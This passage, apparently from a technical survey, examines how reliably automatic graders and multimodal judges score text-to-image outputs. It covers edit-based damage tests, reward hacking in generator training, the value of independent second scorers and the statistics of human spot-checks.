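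The judges may have been right to react to some of the harmless edits. Annotators accepted an edit as harmless if it did not call for a lower score, for example because it didn't contradict the prompt. But the judges' instructions also covered visual quality and composition, which an edit can make slightly worse, and editing may leave traces across the whole picture. If a miss was defined the same way for harmless edits, Gemini chose the unedited original in 86% of those pairs, so it may have caught some of the real errors only because it preferred unedited pictures. For the single ratings, the researchers did not repeat any requests to check how much scores vary by chance, so random variation could account for some of the changed scores.

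### Contrasting prompts and images

FOCUS covers only prompted judges. For embedding and question-answering metrics, Leiter, Asano and colleagues (2025), in *CROC*, built tests from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "a white sheep" and "a blue sheep", with images generated from each. Two kinds of question follow:

- Given one prompt, does the matching image score higher than the other image?
- Given one image, does the matching prompt score higher than the other prompt?

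Each question can start from either sheep, so there are four tests. Only the first kind checks whether a score falls when the image gets worse.

The larger of the two datasets has over a million prompt-image pairs, and nobody checked whether each image matched its prompt. In a sample of this dataset, people picked the matching image about 85% of the time, which suggests many of the images were wrong or unclear. AlignScore, which works like CLIPScore but uses a different model, did about as well as VQAScore on this dataset.

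The smaller dataset covers eight things that generators often get wrong, including counts, body parts and negation. One person spent about 25 hours looking through 60,000 images and removed more than half because they didn't show what the prompt asked for. Three people then chose correctly about 97% of the time on a sample. On these cleaner images, AlignScore fell behind VQAScore, so unchecked images can hide real differences between graders.

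Leiter and colleagues report scaled accuracy, s = 2a − 1, where a is the share of correct choices, so guessing gives 0 and a perfect grader gets 1. In terms of a, CLIPScore, PickScore and the other older metrics chose the right image at most 70% of the time on average, while VQAScore did so at least 85% of the time. When the prompt ruled something out (negation), the older metrics were right less than 58% of the time. Every open-source metric failed at least a quarter of the tests about body parts.

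The older metrics did much better at choosing between two prompts for one image. PickScore was right about 81% of the time, close to VQAScore's group. This casts doubt on tests that change only the text, such as Hessel and colleagues' noun-phrase swap, because a metric can detect a wrong word in a caption but miss the same mistake in a picture.

### Images with more and more errors

A grader should also give lower scores as errors accumulate. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (Saxon, Jahara and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 165 sets of images, each built around one prompt. If the prompt asks for a boy in a green shirt with some fruit, one group of images might have no fruit, another a blue shirt, and a third both errors. The test only compares images along paths where each step adds an error. It never compares the first two groups, because people may disagree about which error is worse.

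The ordering score is the rank correlation between the number of errors and the grader's score, with the sign set so that 100% is perfect. A grader that gives every image in a set the same score gets zero. CLIPScore got 71%, and DSG got 80% with its best model, GPT-4 Vision. On mistakes that generators had made naturally, rather than errors the researchers had planned, the gap was smaller, at 69% and 73%. With some weaker models, DSG did worse than CLIPScore on these mistakes. All of these models are now old, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

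A second measure, the separation score, is less informative. It takes two neighbouring groups of images and finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of their scores:

D = max over x of |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

Here F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares of images in each group that score x or less. CLIPScore got 91% and DSG with GPT-4 Vision got 84%. But D ignores direction, so a grader that always scored the worse images higher would get 100%. Small groups also inflate D. With three images in each group, a grader that returned random numbers without ties would get 57% on average. DSG's scores move in steps and often tie, which lowers its result. CLIPScore's lead is therefore weak evidence that it detects errors better.

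### When a familiar image beats a correct one

An error can also fail to lower the score because something else about the image raises it. Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026), in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*, tested whether graders prefer typical-looking images to correct ones. For example, a prompt might ask for a bird on a rock with a tree stump behind it. The correct image shows a penguin in that scene, while the wrong one shows a robin, a more typical bird, with the stump in front of the rock. Both are birds, so only the position of the stump should affect the score.

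The benchmark has 45,400 such pairs about animals, objects and people. Two multimodal models checked each image against the description used to generate it. The main comparison uses 900 pairs that people also judged.

| Who chose | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of human raters | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| CLIPScore | 25% | 28% | 32% |
| HPSv2 | 25% | 38% | 38% |
| VQAScore | 51% | 47% | 55% |
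| GPT-5 as a judge | 56% | 51% | 54% |

CLIPScore did far worse than guessing. Its scores almost never tie, so it must have scored the wrong image higher in about three quarters of the animal pairs. GPT-5's 56% on animals is harder to interpret because Roy and colleagues count a tie as a failure. GPT-5 could have scored the wrong image higher in the other 44% of pairs, or it could have given many of those pairs equal scores.

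The two images also differ in both the type of subject and the error, so a failure doesn't show that the grader didn't detect the stump. The error may have lowered the score, but the robin may have affected it more. Either cause is equally bad for someone choosing between images, but someone repairing the grader needs to know which it was. Testing a further pair with a robin in both images would help to find out.

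Roy and colleagues also trained a grader on 12,000 of their pairs. On new pairs, it chose the correct image 91 to 98% of the time, more often than people did. But it agreed with individual human choices only slightly more often than expected by chance, given how often each picked the correct image. Once developers train a grader on a particular damage test, a high score on that test is no longer good evidence that the grader will catch other errors.

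### A paired test to run

A tester can measure missed errors and false alarms together by making two edited copies of each image. Suppose the prompt is "a red bicycle leaning against a wall". In the damaged copy, the bicycle is blue. In the harmless copy, the bicycle is still red, but the wall changes from grey to beige, which doesn't matter because the prompt doesn't mention the wall's colour. The tester should use the same editing tool for both copies and edit areas of similar size, so that any traces of editing affect both. This avoids the main weakness of comparing edited images with untouched originals.

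The test has four steps:

1. Collect about 200 images that people have confirmed match their prompts, and make both copies of each.
2. Have a person check every copy without knowing which kind it is meant to be. Replace any damaged copy without a clear error and any harmless copy with one.
3. Score the original twice, and each copy once, in mixed order. This takes 800 grader runs for 200 images.
4. Use the two scores of the original to set a threshold t that random variation rarely exceeds, for example a drop that occurs in only 5% of repeats.

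For each copy I′ of an image I, the drop in score is

Δ = J(p, I) − J(p, I′)

The miss rate is the share of damaged copies for which Δ is t or less, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless copies for which Δ is greater than t. Reporting both rates exposes graders that do well on only one of them. A grader that always returns the same score has a miss rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 0%, while one that marks down every edited image by more than t has the reverse.

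Suppose the score drops by more than t for 150 of the 200 damaged copies and 40 of the 200 harmless ones. The miss rate is 25% and the false-alarm rate is 20%. Drops this large are 55 percentage points more common among the damaged copies than among the harmless ones. If 30 images had such a drop for both copies, the 95% interval for this difference is about 47 to 63 points.

The tester should also count how often the damaged copy scores lower than the harmless copy of the same image, with ties counting as half. This needs no threshold. Constant scores and random scores both give 50%, and a perfect grader gets 100%. If the judge compares images, the tester can show it the two copies side by side in both orders and count contradictory choices as ties. The tester should then have the judge compare the original with each copy separately, to find out how often a harmless edit results in a tie.

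The damaged copies should contain errors that the generator makes, since a judge that catches wrong colours may still miss impossible shadows. Measuring results for each type of error takes more images than measuring the overall rates. With 20 damaged copies of one type, a miss rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

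## Second scorers: evidence from training runs and from disagreement

A grader can do well on a fixed set of test images and still mislead a developer who uses its scores to choose images. An image can score highly because it is good or because the grader overrates it, so choosing by score favours overrated images. The same scores then can't be used to judge how good the chosen images are. A second scorer that isn't used in selection or training gives a fairer estimate.

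Suppose a generator makes eight images for one prompt. Their true quality has a standard deviation of 5 points, and the grader adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 10. If both are normally distributed, the scores have a standard deviation of √(5² + 10²), or 11.2 points, and the highest of the eight scores is on average 15.9 points above the mean. Quality accounts for only 25/125 of the variance in scores, so the image with the highest score is on average only 3.2 points better than the mean. A second scorer whose errors were independent of the grader's would, on average, score that image 3.2 points above the mean. If its errors were as large as the grader's and had a correlation of 0.5 with them, it would score the image 9.5 points above the mean, three times the true gain.

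Training on a score can do more damage than using it to select images, because reward hacking can make types of images common that were rare when the grader was tested. The usual warning sign is that the training score keeps rising while a second score stalls or falls.

### Training runs in which the scores diverged

In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the generator FLUX.1-dev to draw legible writing, using text-recognition software to score each picture from 0 to 1. They compared their own method, GDRO, with the existing method Flow-GRPO, which makes several images per prompt and shifts the generator towards those that score above the group's average. Their second scorer was UnifiedReward, a multimodal model that rates alignment with the prompt, coherence and style from 1 to 5. They also asked 21 people to choose the best of four pictures, one from each version, in 20 sets.

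| Version | Text score | UnifiedReward average | Corrected score | Chosen for quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev before training | 0.584 | 3.43 | 0.449 | 33.1% |
| Flow-GRPO, step 160 | 0.871 | 3.40 | 0.548 | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, step 400 | 0.954 | 3.29 | 0.481 | 8.1% |
| GDRO, step 300 | 0.872 | 3.42 | 0.570 | 33.8% |

Between steps 160 and 400, Flow-GRPO's text score rose, but its UnifiedReward average fell and people chose its pictures less than half as often. The generator had learned to draw huge, upright letters, which are easy for the software to read but crowd out the rest of the scene. One such picture scored a perfect 1.0, while a GDRO picture with correct but slanted writing scored 0.50. When people compared the trained versions on text accuracy, 83% of their votes were ties.

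The corrected score combines the text score r with the UnifiedReward average û:

r_corrected = r × (û − 3) + 0.2

At step 400, this gives 0.954 × 0.295 + 0.2 = 0.481. The 0.2 only makes the charts easier to draw, but the choice of 3 strongly affects the score. From the start of training to step 400, û fell by 4%, while û − 3 fell by 31%. Subtracting 2 instead of 3 would give step 400 a higher score than step 160, hiding the decline. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the corrected score can't measure reward hacking precisely.

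UnifiedReward's average was also slow to fall. By step 160 it had dropped by only 0.03 points, but people already chose Flow-GRPO's pictures for quality about half as often as the original model's. The corrected score had risen by 0.1. Some of that rise was justified, since the writing had improved, but a developer who stopped training when the corrected score peaked would have accepted a large loss of quality.

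A second task shows that a secondary rating can miss damage to the pictures when it measures nearly the same thing as the training score. GenEval checks whether a picture contains the requested objects with the right colours, numbers and positions. Flow-GRPO raised this score from 0.618 to 0.893 while its pictures turned into almost flat drawings. UnifiedReward's ratings for coherence and style fell, but its alignment rating rose from 3.30 to 3.45. A prompt such as "a photo of two trains" specifies no other details, so losing them doesn't reduce the match. Wang and colleagues therefore left alignment out of û for this task, and the corrected score ended at 0.464, almost exactly where it had started. The choice is reasonable, but a tester should decide which ratings to use before seeing the results.

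Two generators can also get nearly the same training score and differ greatly in quality. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3 with Flow-GRPO and with their own method, Adv-GRPO. With PickScore as the reward, the two methods reached 22.82 and 22.78, up from 21.70 before training. With text recognition as the reward, both reached 0.91, up from 0.58. Twelve evaluators made 12,000 judgments over ten comparisons of the pictures. They preferred Adv-GRPO's pictures for quality 70.0% of the time after training on PickScore, and for aesthetics 85.3% of the time after training on text recognition.

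Adv-GRPO includes a check that needs no second scorer. It compares the reward model's average score for pictures from the generator being trained with its average for high-quality reference pictures from another generator. If the first average is higher, Mao and colleagues treat this as a sign of possible reward hacking and retrain the reward model to tell the two groups apart. A tester can make the same comparison without the retraining, but a higher average is only a reason to look at the pictures, because the generator may really be making better pictures than the references.

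Secondary scores can contradict each other too. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using the preference model HPSv3 as the reward, then tested it on two benchmarks for following prompts. With short prompts, the trained model's score fell from 61.0 to 58.8 on UniGenBench++ but rose from 65.3 to 68.8 on TIIF. The biggest loss on UniGenBench++ was on prompts that test grammar, and the biggest gain on TIIF was in drawing written text. One prompt asked for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball, and the trained model added a person, an addition that HPSv3 rewarded.

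Kao and colleagues' own reward did better on both benchmarks, with 62.7 and 71.6. It is a weighted sum of the probabilities that a multimodal model gives to "yes" when asked whether the picture satisfies each of 20 written rules. The weights were learned from 256 human choices. Thirty people picked the best of four pictures for each of 20 prompts, and they chose the one from the version that used this reward 44.8% of the time, against 25% by chance. The paper's 95% interval of 40.7 to 48.9% appears to treat the votes as independent, so it is probably too narrow for a claim about new prompts.

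In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tracked eight scores while training the generator Janus-Pro on different rewards. Training on HPS, a preference model, raised HPS and an aesthetic score but lowered the prompt-matching scores. Training on an object detector, or on ORM, a model that judges whether a picture matches its prompt, did the reverse. Training on HPS and the detector together gave steadier gains, but the pictures were still oversaturated.

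GPT-4o, which took no part in the training, also rated the finished models. Training the larger version of Janus-Pro on HPS raised its aesthetic rating from 0.553 to 0.653 but lowered its realism rating from 0.547 to 0.475. Both ratings rose for the smaller version, which started at 0.355 for realism. The same reward can therefore reduce realism in a better generator even though it improves realism in a weaker one.

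### When a second scorer adds little

Every reward that Hong and colleagues tried led to pictures with structural faults, such as duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, they collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one picture that people had judged clean and one they had judged faulty. Choosing at random would favour the clean picture in about 101 pairs.

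| Scorer | Clean picture higher | Tie | Faulty picture higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |

None of them is reliable. ImageReward was the most accurate, at 68% with ties counted as half. UnifiedReward was right in 78% of the pairs where its scores differed, but it gave both pictures the same score in almost half of all pairs. A steady UnifiedReward score during training is therefore weak evidence that the pictures have no such faults. Two of the visual quality scorers, Aesthetic Score and MANIQA, favoured the faulty picture in about 60% of pairs, so adding either would make matters worse.

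Hong and colleagues then built a scorer for this gap. They automatically refined the wording of a question about artefacts and put it to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which favoured the clean picture in 161 pairs. That figure may be too high, because they don't say that these pairs were separate from the roughly 200 examples used to refine the question. The training results are better evidence. Adding this scorer to HPS during training raised GPT-4o's realism rating for the larger generator from 0.475 to 0.661, while the aesthetic rating fell from 0.653 to 0.582.

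Two scorers are likely to share errors if they start from the same model. PickScore and HPSv2 both build on CLIP, so they may both miss whatever its image vector leaves out. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* reports training FLUX.2-dev with a published recipe that combines PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore, and adds rewards for objects and writing at some stages. A Gemini judge preferred the trained model to the original in only 29.0% of comparisons. The recipe also differed in other ways from the better ones in the study, but using three related scorers didn't prevent the decline.

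Shared training data or shared taste among raters can also give two scorers the same bias. If the raters for two preference datasets liked vivid colours, models trained on either dataset will reward oversaturation, even if the models have different designs. Rewording one judge's instructions gives several scores, but they all come from the same model and can share its biases.

### How much independence is worth

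Suppose that two scorers each give a yes/no verdict on whether a picture has a fault, and that they are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

With p₁ = p₂ = 0.15, this is 0.0225 + 0.1275ρ.

| Two scorers, each wrong 15% of the time | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 |
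|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Verdicts differ | 25.5% | 12.8% |
| Share of one scorer's errors that the other contradicts | 85% | 42.5% |
| Wrong when they agree | 3.0% | 9.9% |

Scorers with correlated errors agree more often, which can look reassuring. In this example, the correlated pair agrees on 87% of pictures and the independent pair on 75%. But when the correlated pair agrees, it is more than three times as likely to be wrong as the independent pair is when it agrees.

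To measure ρ, a tester needs pictures that people have labelled. Suppose that there are 400 of them. Both scorers are wrong on 30, each is wrong alone on another 30, and both are right on 310. Each scorer's error rate is 60/400, or 0.15, and both are wrong on 0.075 of the pictures. Solving the formula for ρ gives

ρ = (0.075 − 0.15²) / (0.15 × 0.85) = 0.41

The 95% interval for ρ is about 0.29 to 0.53, so 400 labels are enough to show that the errors are related but not to measure ρ precisely. For numerical scores, the tester puts both scorers on the scale of the human ratings, subtracts the human rating from each score, and correlates the differences. Correlating the raw scores would not show whether the errors are related, because the scores of two accurate scorers correlate even when their errors do not.

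Mistakes in the human labels make ρ look too high. If 5% of the labels are wrong, two perfect scorers will both appear wrong on exactly those pictures, so their errors will seem to have a correlation of 1. Several people should therefore label each picture, or at least those that both scorers seem to get wrong. The pictures should also come from the trained generator, because training can make an initially rare shared error common, as with the flat drawings that raised both GenEval and UnifiedReward's alignment rating.

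### Rules for combining scorers

PickScore values are around 22 and UnifiedReward's ratings stop at 5, so scores like these need a common scale before they can be compared. A simple method is to subtract each scorer's mean over a set of pictures from its scores and divide by its standard deviation.

Averaging two scorers, like averaging crops, reduces only the error they don't share. It also lets one high score make up for a low one. Mao and colleagues trained a generator with Flow-GRPO on PickScore and text recognition together. The text score reached 0.91, as high as with text recognition alone, while PickScore ended at 21.60, slightly below its value before training. Weights learned from human choices, like those of Kao and colleagues, can improve an average, but they reflect the pictures people compared and may not suit the pictures the generator later learns to make.

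Taking the minimum prevents this kind of compensation. A picture with scores of 90 and 50 has an average of 70, almost the same as one with 72 and 70, but its minimum is 20 points lower. The minimum also tends to be too low, even when each scorer is correct on average. If the scorers' errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 10 points, the minimum is 5.6 points too low on average, so a tester shouldn't compare it with a score from a single scorer. A similar rule for verdicts accepts a picture only if both scorers pass it. If each scorer wrongly rejects 15% of good pictures, the rule rejects 28% of them when the errors are independent and 21% when ρ is 0.5.

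A third option is to keep the scores separate and have a person inspect the pictures on which they disagree. In the example with 15% error rates, the person would inspect about a quarter of the pictures if the errors are independent and an eighth if ρ is 0.5, but the shorter list would contain fewer of the errors. When time is limited, pictures with a high training score and a low secondary score should come first, because reward hacking produces that pattern.

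A secondary scorer can also act as a veto during training. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* uses detectors for two known faults, garbled writing and the drift towards photorealism mentioned earlier. If z is the standardised score from the preference model, and v is 1 when a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise, the generator receives

z′ = z − v × max(z, 0)

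The veto caps a faulty picture's preference score at 0, so a score of 1.2 becomes 0 and a score of −0.5 stays the same. A picture without the fault gets no bonus, so the generator can't earn extra reward by satisfying the detector's criteria. A Gemini judge preferred the model trained with the veto to the original model in 63.5% of comparisons, but the figure was only 52.6% when the researchers instead added the detectors' verdicts to the reward. Training without detectors reached 64.2%, so the veto brought no overall gain. Averaging the weights of the veto-trained model and the model trained without detectors gave the best result, 66.0%.

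Once a scorer contributes to training, even as a veto, it can no longer serve as a second scorer, and the developer needs another one to check the result. Using a scorer to choose between saved versions of a generator also makes it less useful as an independent check, though more slowly.

A prompted judge can also use specialist scores as extra information. In *Vision Language Models Learn to Assess Images with Specialists*, Do, Yoon and colleagues gave a judge the results of an object detector, a written description of the picture's aesthetics, the share of the picture that showed artefacts, and a quality score. For edits, they added measures of how similar the faces and the whole picture were to the original. The judge then gave its own verdict based on all of this.

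| Human ratings or choices | GPT-4o alone | With all specialists | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | With all specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo edits, accuracy on pairs | 64.4% | 66.7% | 78.2% | 74.6% |
| ImageReward, accuracy on pairs | 57.7% | 58.0% | 61.8% | 60.8% |
| ImageReward, correlation | 0.318 | 0.394 | 0.315 | 0.345 |
| AIGIQA-30K, correlation | 0.723 | 0.805 | 0.643 | 0.658 |

With help, GPT-4o improved on all four tests. On AIGIQA-30K, its correlation with human judgments was higher than both its unaided result and the quality specialist's 0.753, so the two must have made partly different errors. Gemini got better at rating single pictures but worse at choosing between two, getting 16 fewer of 444 pairs right. On photo edits, Gemini was already right in 78% of pairs without help, while the quality specialist's accuracy was only 22%, so some of the extra information was probably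 misleading.

Letting the judge pick its own specialists didn't solve this, as Gemini's accuracy on the edits was still 76.6%. Do and colleagues also searched for the best set of specialists for each test, but even that raised Gemini's accuracy by only 0.2 points, to 78.4%. A tester should therefore try the judge with and without each specialist on labelled pictures from the actual task.

### What disagreement between judges shows

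Benchmarks increasingly use several judges, but high agreement between them can mean little. In *RS-RIE-Bench* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for editing satellite and aerial pictures, GPT-5.1 rates each edit from 1 to 5 on whether the changed area is plausible, whether the rest is intact and whether the picture still looks as if it came from the original sensor. An edit passes only if it scores 5 on all three. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5 rated the same edits, and all three judges agreed on whether an edit passed in 75.6% of cases.

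However, GPT-5.1 passed only about 9% of the edits. If the other two judges passed the same share at random, all three would agree about 75% of the time, nearly always on a fail. Under that assumption, the agreement on passes is hardly better than chance. The agreement on the ratings themselves is more convincing, with a weighted kappa of 0.722, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

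Experts reviewed 832 of the edits, and their ratings had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.91 with GPT-5.1's. But when GPT-5.1 gave a changed area 2 points or more, the experts' average was 0.6 to 0.9 points lower. The three judges agreed with each other about as well on this rating as on the others, so they could all be too generous despite agreeing. Dong and colleagues compared only GPT-5.1 with the experts.

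Disagreement is more informative when two judges reach opposite conclusions about a training run. In the study that tested the veto, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each compared the trained models with the original FLUX.2-dev. The table shows how often each judge preferred the trained model.

| Training reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Arena preference model alone | 50.7% | 41.7% |
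| PickScore alone | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| Full recipe with the Arena preference model | 66.0% | 57.2% |
| Full recipe with PickScore | 62.6% | 62.3% |

With one preference model as the only reward, which model gave the better result depends on the judge, so anyone who used a single judge could have reported either answer. Both judges score the full recipes higher than the original, but the size of the gain differs between them.

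Gemini's scores were also used to choose which of five saved versions to report for each run, which biases its win rates upwards. This can explain only a small part of the 9-point gap for the full recipe with the Arena model. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so choosing the best of five equally good versions would inflate it by about 1.5 points at most. The PickScore versions were chosen in the same way, and their gap is almost zero. The gap is more likely due to the judges favouring different kinds of images.

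Public votes provide a check on both judges. On the Arena leaderboard, where people compare pictures without knowing which model made them, the trained FLUX.2-dev is rated 69 Elo points above the original. Under the usual Elo formula, that lead corresponds to winning 1/(1 + 10^(−69/400)), or about 60%, of direct comparisons, with a range of roughly 57 to 62% given the margins of error on the two ratings. The 60% figure lies between the judges' estimates for the full recipe with the Arena model, although the voters used different prompts and mostly compared each of the two models with other models.

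## Human spot-checks: what a sample of inspected images can show

When two judges disagree about a training run, people can help to decide which is right, but they can rarely look at every image. A spot-check gives them a sample. It can serve three purposes, which need different samples:

- To estimate how often the grader is wrong, the tester draws images at random from all those it scored.
- To find out what kinds of mistakes the grader makes, the tester looks where mistakes are likely, such as images on which two scorers disagree.
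- To confirm that a change made for a robustness test was harmless, people compare the altered copies with the originals.

Images picked because they look suspicious give a misleading error rate. Suppose an automatic scorer gets 400 of 10,000 images wrong, or 4%. A second scorer disagrees with the first on 500 images, which include 200 of the mistakes. Someone who inspects a random 100 of those 500 will find about 40 mistakes, enough to sort into types, while a random 100 of all the images would contain about four. But 40% is ten times the true error rate, and the inspector will never see the 200 mistakes that both scorers make.

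In a test of harmless changes with 200 images, people can check every copy, so no sampling is needed. A larger test needs a separate random sample for each type of change, like the 30 examples per cue in Huang and colleagues' study of edited images.

### What the sample size allows

Finding no mistakes in a small sample proves little. If the grader is wrong on a share p of all images, the chance that n random images contain no mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with the sample at 95% confidence:

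p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 images this is 9.5%, and for 300 it is 1.0%. Dividing 3 by n gives nearly the same answer. If people do find mistakes, and agree with the grader on a share a of the images, the 95% margin of error is about

±1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n)

| Random images inspected | Highest error rate still possible after no mistakes | Margin around 85% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | ±12.8 points |
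| 100 | 3.0% | ±7.0 points |
| 300 | 1.0% | ±4.0 points |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | ±2.2 points |

So 85% agreement on 100 images means somewhere between 78% and 92%, and halving the margin takes four times as many images.

Rankings of generators need large samples too. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) had people rate images from four generators for 1,000 captions, then drew smaller sets of captions at random to see whether the ranking held. With few captions, it often changed by chance. They say more than 100 captions are needed in one place and more than 500 in another. Many of the evaluations they surveyed used fewer than 100 samples per generator, which is too few by either figure.

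The formulas above also assume that the images are independent, which they aren't if several come from one prompt. *T2I-ReasonBench* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether generators can work out what a prompt implies, such as the meaning of an idiom. To validate its automatic score, three postgraduate students scored 640 images, which eight generators made from 80 prompts, 20 drawn at random from each of four categories. If the grader's errors on two images from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the 640 images give as much information about the error rate as 640/(1 + 7 × 0.3), or about 206, independent ones. A tester who only wants the error rate can avoid this loss by taking one image per prompt.

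Sun and colleagues also used the human scores to choose among 12 combinations of models for writing and answering the evaluation questions. The best combination had an average rank correlation of 0.745 with the human scores. That figure is probably a little too high, because they used the same scores to choose the combination.

### Sampling the highest scores separately

In stratified sampling, the tester divides the images into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. The overall error rate is the average of the groups' rates, weighted by each group's share W of all images:

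p = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + …

The images with the highest scores should be sampled as a separate stratum, because developers keep these images and choosing by score favours images that were scored too highly. Otani and colleagues found an extreme case in LAFITE, a generator trained partly on CLIP's own outputs. Its images had an average CLIPScore of 0.82, higher than the 0.76 for real photographs with their captions. But people rated the match between image and text at 3.73 out of 5 for LAFITE and 4.78 for the photographs.

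Suppose that the top 500 of 10,000 images form one stratum and the rest another, and that people inspect 100 images from each. They find 20 mistakes in the top stratum and 4 in the other. The overall error rate is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 4% = 4.8%, whereas pooling the 200 images without weights would give 12%. The margin around the top stratum's 20% error rate is about 8 points. It would be about 25 points with a simple random sample of 200, which would contain only about 10 of the top images. However, stratifying this way widens the margin for the overall rate from 3.0 points to 3.7. Estimators that also use the automatic scores of the uninspected images, which the next section covers, can narrow that margin.

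Published human studies also often oversample some groups, so their raw averages don't describe the whole benchmark. *VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) contains 309 questions built from comparison figures in computer vision papers. Each question asks which of two to four method outputs is best on a named criterion, such as sharp boundaries, and the answer key is the source paper's claim. The human study used 150 of these questions, including every question from the three smallest categories. Those categories make up 20% of the benchmark but 41% of the sample. Oversampling them was sensible because a random sample would have included only a few questions from the smallest category, but an overall rate would need to weight each category by its share of the benchmark.

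*TextCanvasBench* (2026) tests how well generators draw long passages of writing. Its human study covered all 38 subcategories and also favoured hard cases, giving priority to prompts with more text. People rated 900 images, made by nine generators from 100 prompts. The human ranking of the generators had a correlation of 0.983 with the automatic one, with only one pair of neighbours swapped. This is weak evidence that the automatic scores are right for single images, because the generators differed so much that a grader could rank them correctly and still make many mistakes on individual images. On one of the four qualities, their automatic scores ranged from 4 to 99 out of 100.

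### How much people agree

Two people can give the same answer by luck, so raw agreement makes raters look more consistent than they are. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the study by Vu and colleagues, two raters both chose an output on 88 questions, and they chose the same one on 62 (70.5%). The reported kappa, which measures the share of possible agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved, is 0.59. This implies a chance agreement of about 28%, since (0.705 − 0.28)/(1 − 0.28) = 0.59.

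Even this kappa leaves out much of the two raters' disagreement, because it covers only questions that both decided. After an audit, 126 of the 150 questions remained for analysis. One rater answered "cannot tell" on 0.8% of them and the other on 30.2%. The raters chose the same output on 49% of the 126 questions. A report should give the share of "cannot tell" answers next to the agreement figure.

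Many studies use Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. It works with any number of raters, and it can treat ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. Alpha varies widely with the prompts. Otani and colleagues obtained 0.48 for how well images matched ordinary photo captions, but only 0.19 on DrawBench, a set of deliberately difficult prompts. *TerraVis* (2026), which tested whether images were consistent with how the world works, reports 0.69 on one prompt set and 0.51 on another. In *TextCanvasBench*, alpha also varied with the quality being rated, from 0.62 for layout and style to 0.78 for well-formed letters.

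Raters disagree more about long prompts. In one prompt set used by Wiles and colleagues, the prompts with the most disagreement averaged 173 characters, compared with 54 for those with the most agreement. Raters also struggled with prompts that required special knowledge, such as one for a bottle of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink. Dropping these prompts raises agreement but also makes the test easier. When Wiles and colleagues kept only prompts on which raters were consistent, about half of one set and three quarters of the other remained.

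Disagreement between raters also limits how well any grader can do. Suppose that two people's ratings of the same images have a correlation of r and that their errors are independent. The average of k ratings then has a reliability of

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

and even a perfect grader would have a correlation of only √R with it. With r = 0.5 and three raters, R is 0.75 and the limit is 0.87. Anyone reading a correlation such as the 0.745 in *T2I-ReasonBench* should compare it with such a limit rather than with 1.

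### How the question shapes the answer

Papers on image generation have often documented human evaluation poorly. Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 such papers, mostly from 2017 to 2022, and found that only 20 used human evaluation. Of these, only four stated how many ratings each image received, and none reported how well the raters agreed.

They also showed that the wording of questions and labels affects how much raters agree. Two groups rated the same 200 pictures, half of them real photographs, on a scale from 1 to 5. The first group saw general questions and labels, while the second saw specific ones, including whether the picture looked AI-generated or real. With the specific wording, agreement between raters (alpha) rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for realism and from 0.07 to 0.26 for matching the caption.

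Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, went further and changed the answer format. The same six raters used every format, on images that three generators made from 30 prompts per task.

| What people judged | Form of the answer | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Visual artefacts | Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.39 |
| Visual artefacts | Painting over the faulty areas | 0.82 |
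| Written text | Yes or no | 0.63 |
| Written text | Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.81 |
| Written text | Each word marked right or wrong | 0.89 |
| Landmarks, styles and named things | Yes or no | 0.47 |
| Landmarks, styles and named things | Yes or no, with three reference pictures | 0.57 |
| Landmarks, styles and named things | Rating from 1 to 5, with three reference pictures | 0.64 |

The reference pictures also cut the share of "unsure" answers from 63% to 2.5%, so most of the raters' doubts had come from not knowing what the landmark or style looked like. For artefacts, Eldesokey and colleagues report that the share of images with extreme disagreement fell from 62.2% to 0%. That drop is less impressive than the rise in alpha, because extreme disagreement meant a gap of at least 40% of the scale, which for painted areas is 40% of the picture. In the paper's full evaluation, raters painted less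 than 1% of the picture on average, so a gap that large was hardly possible.

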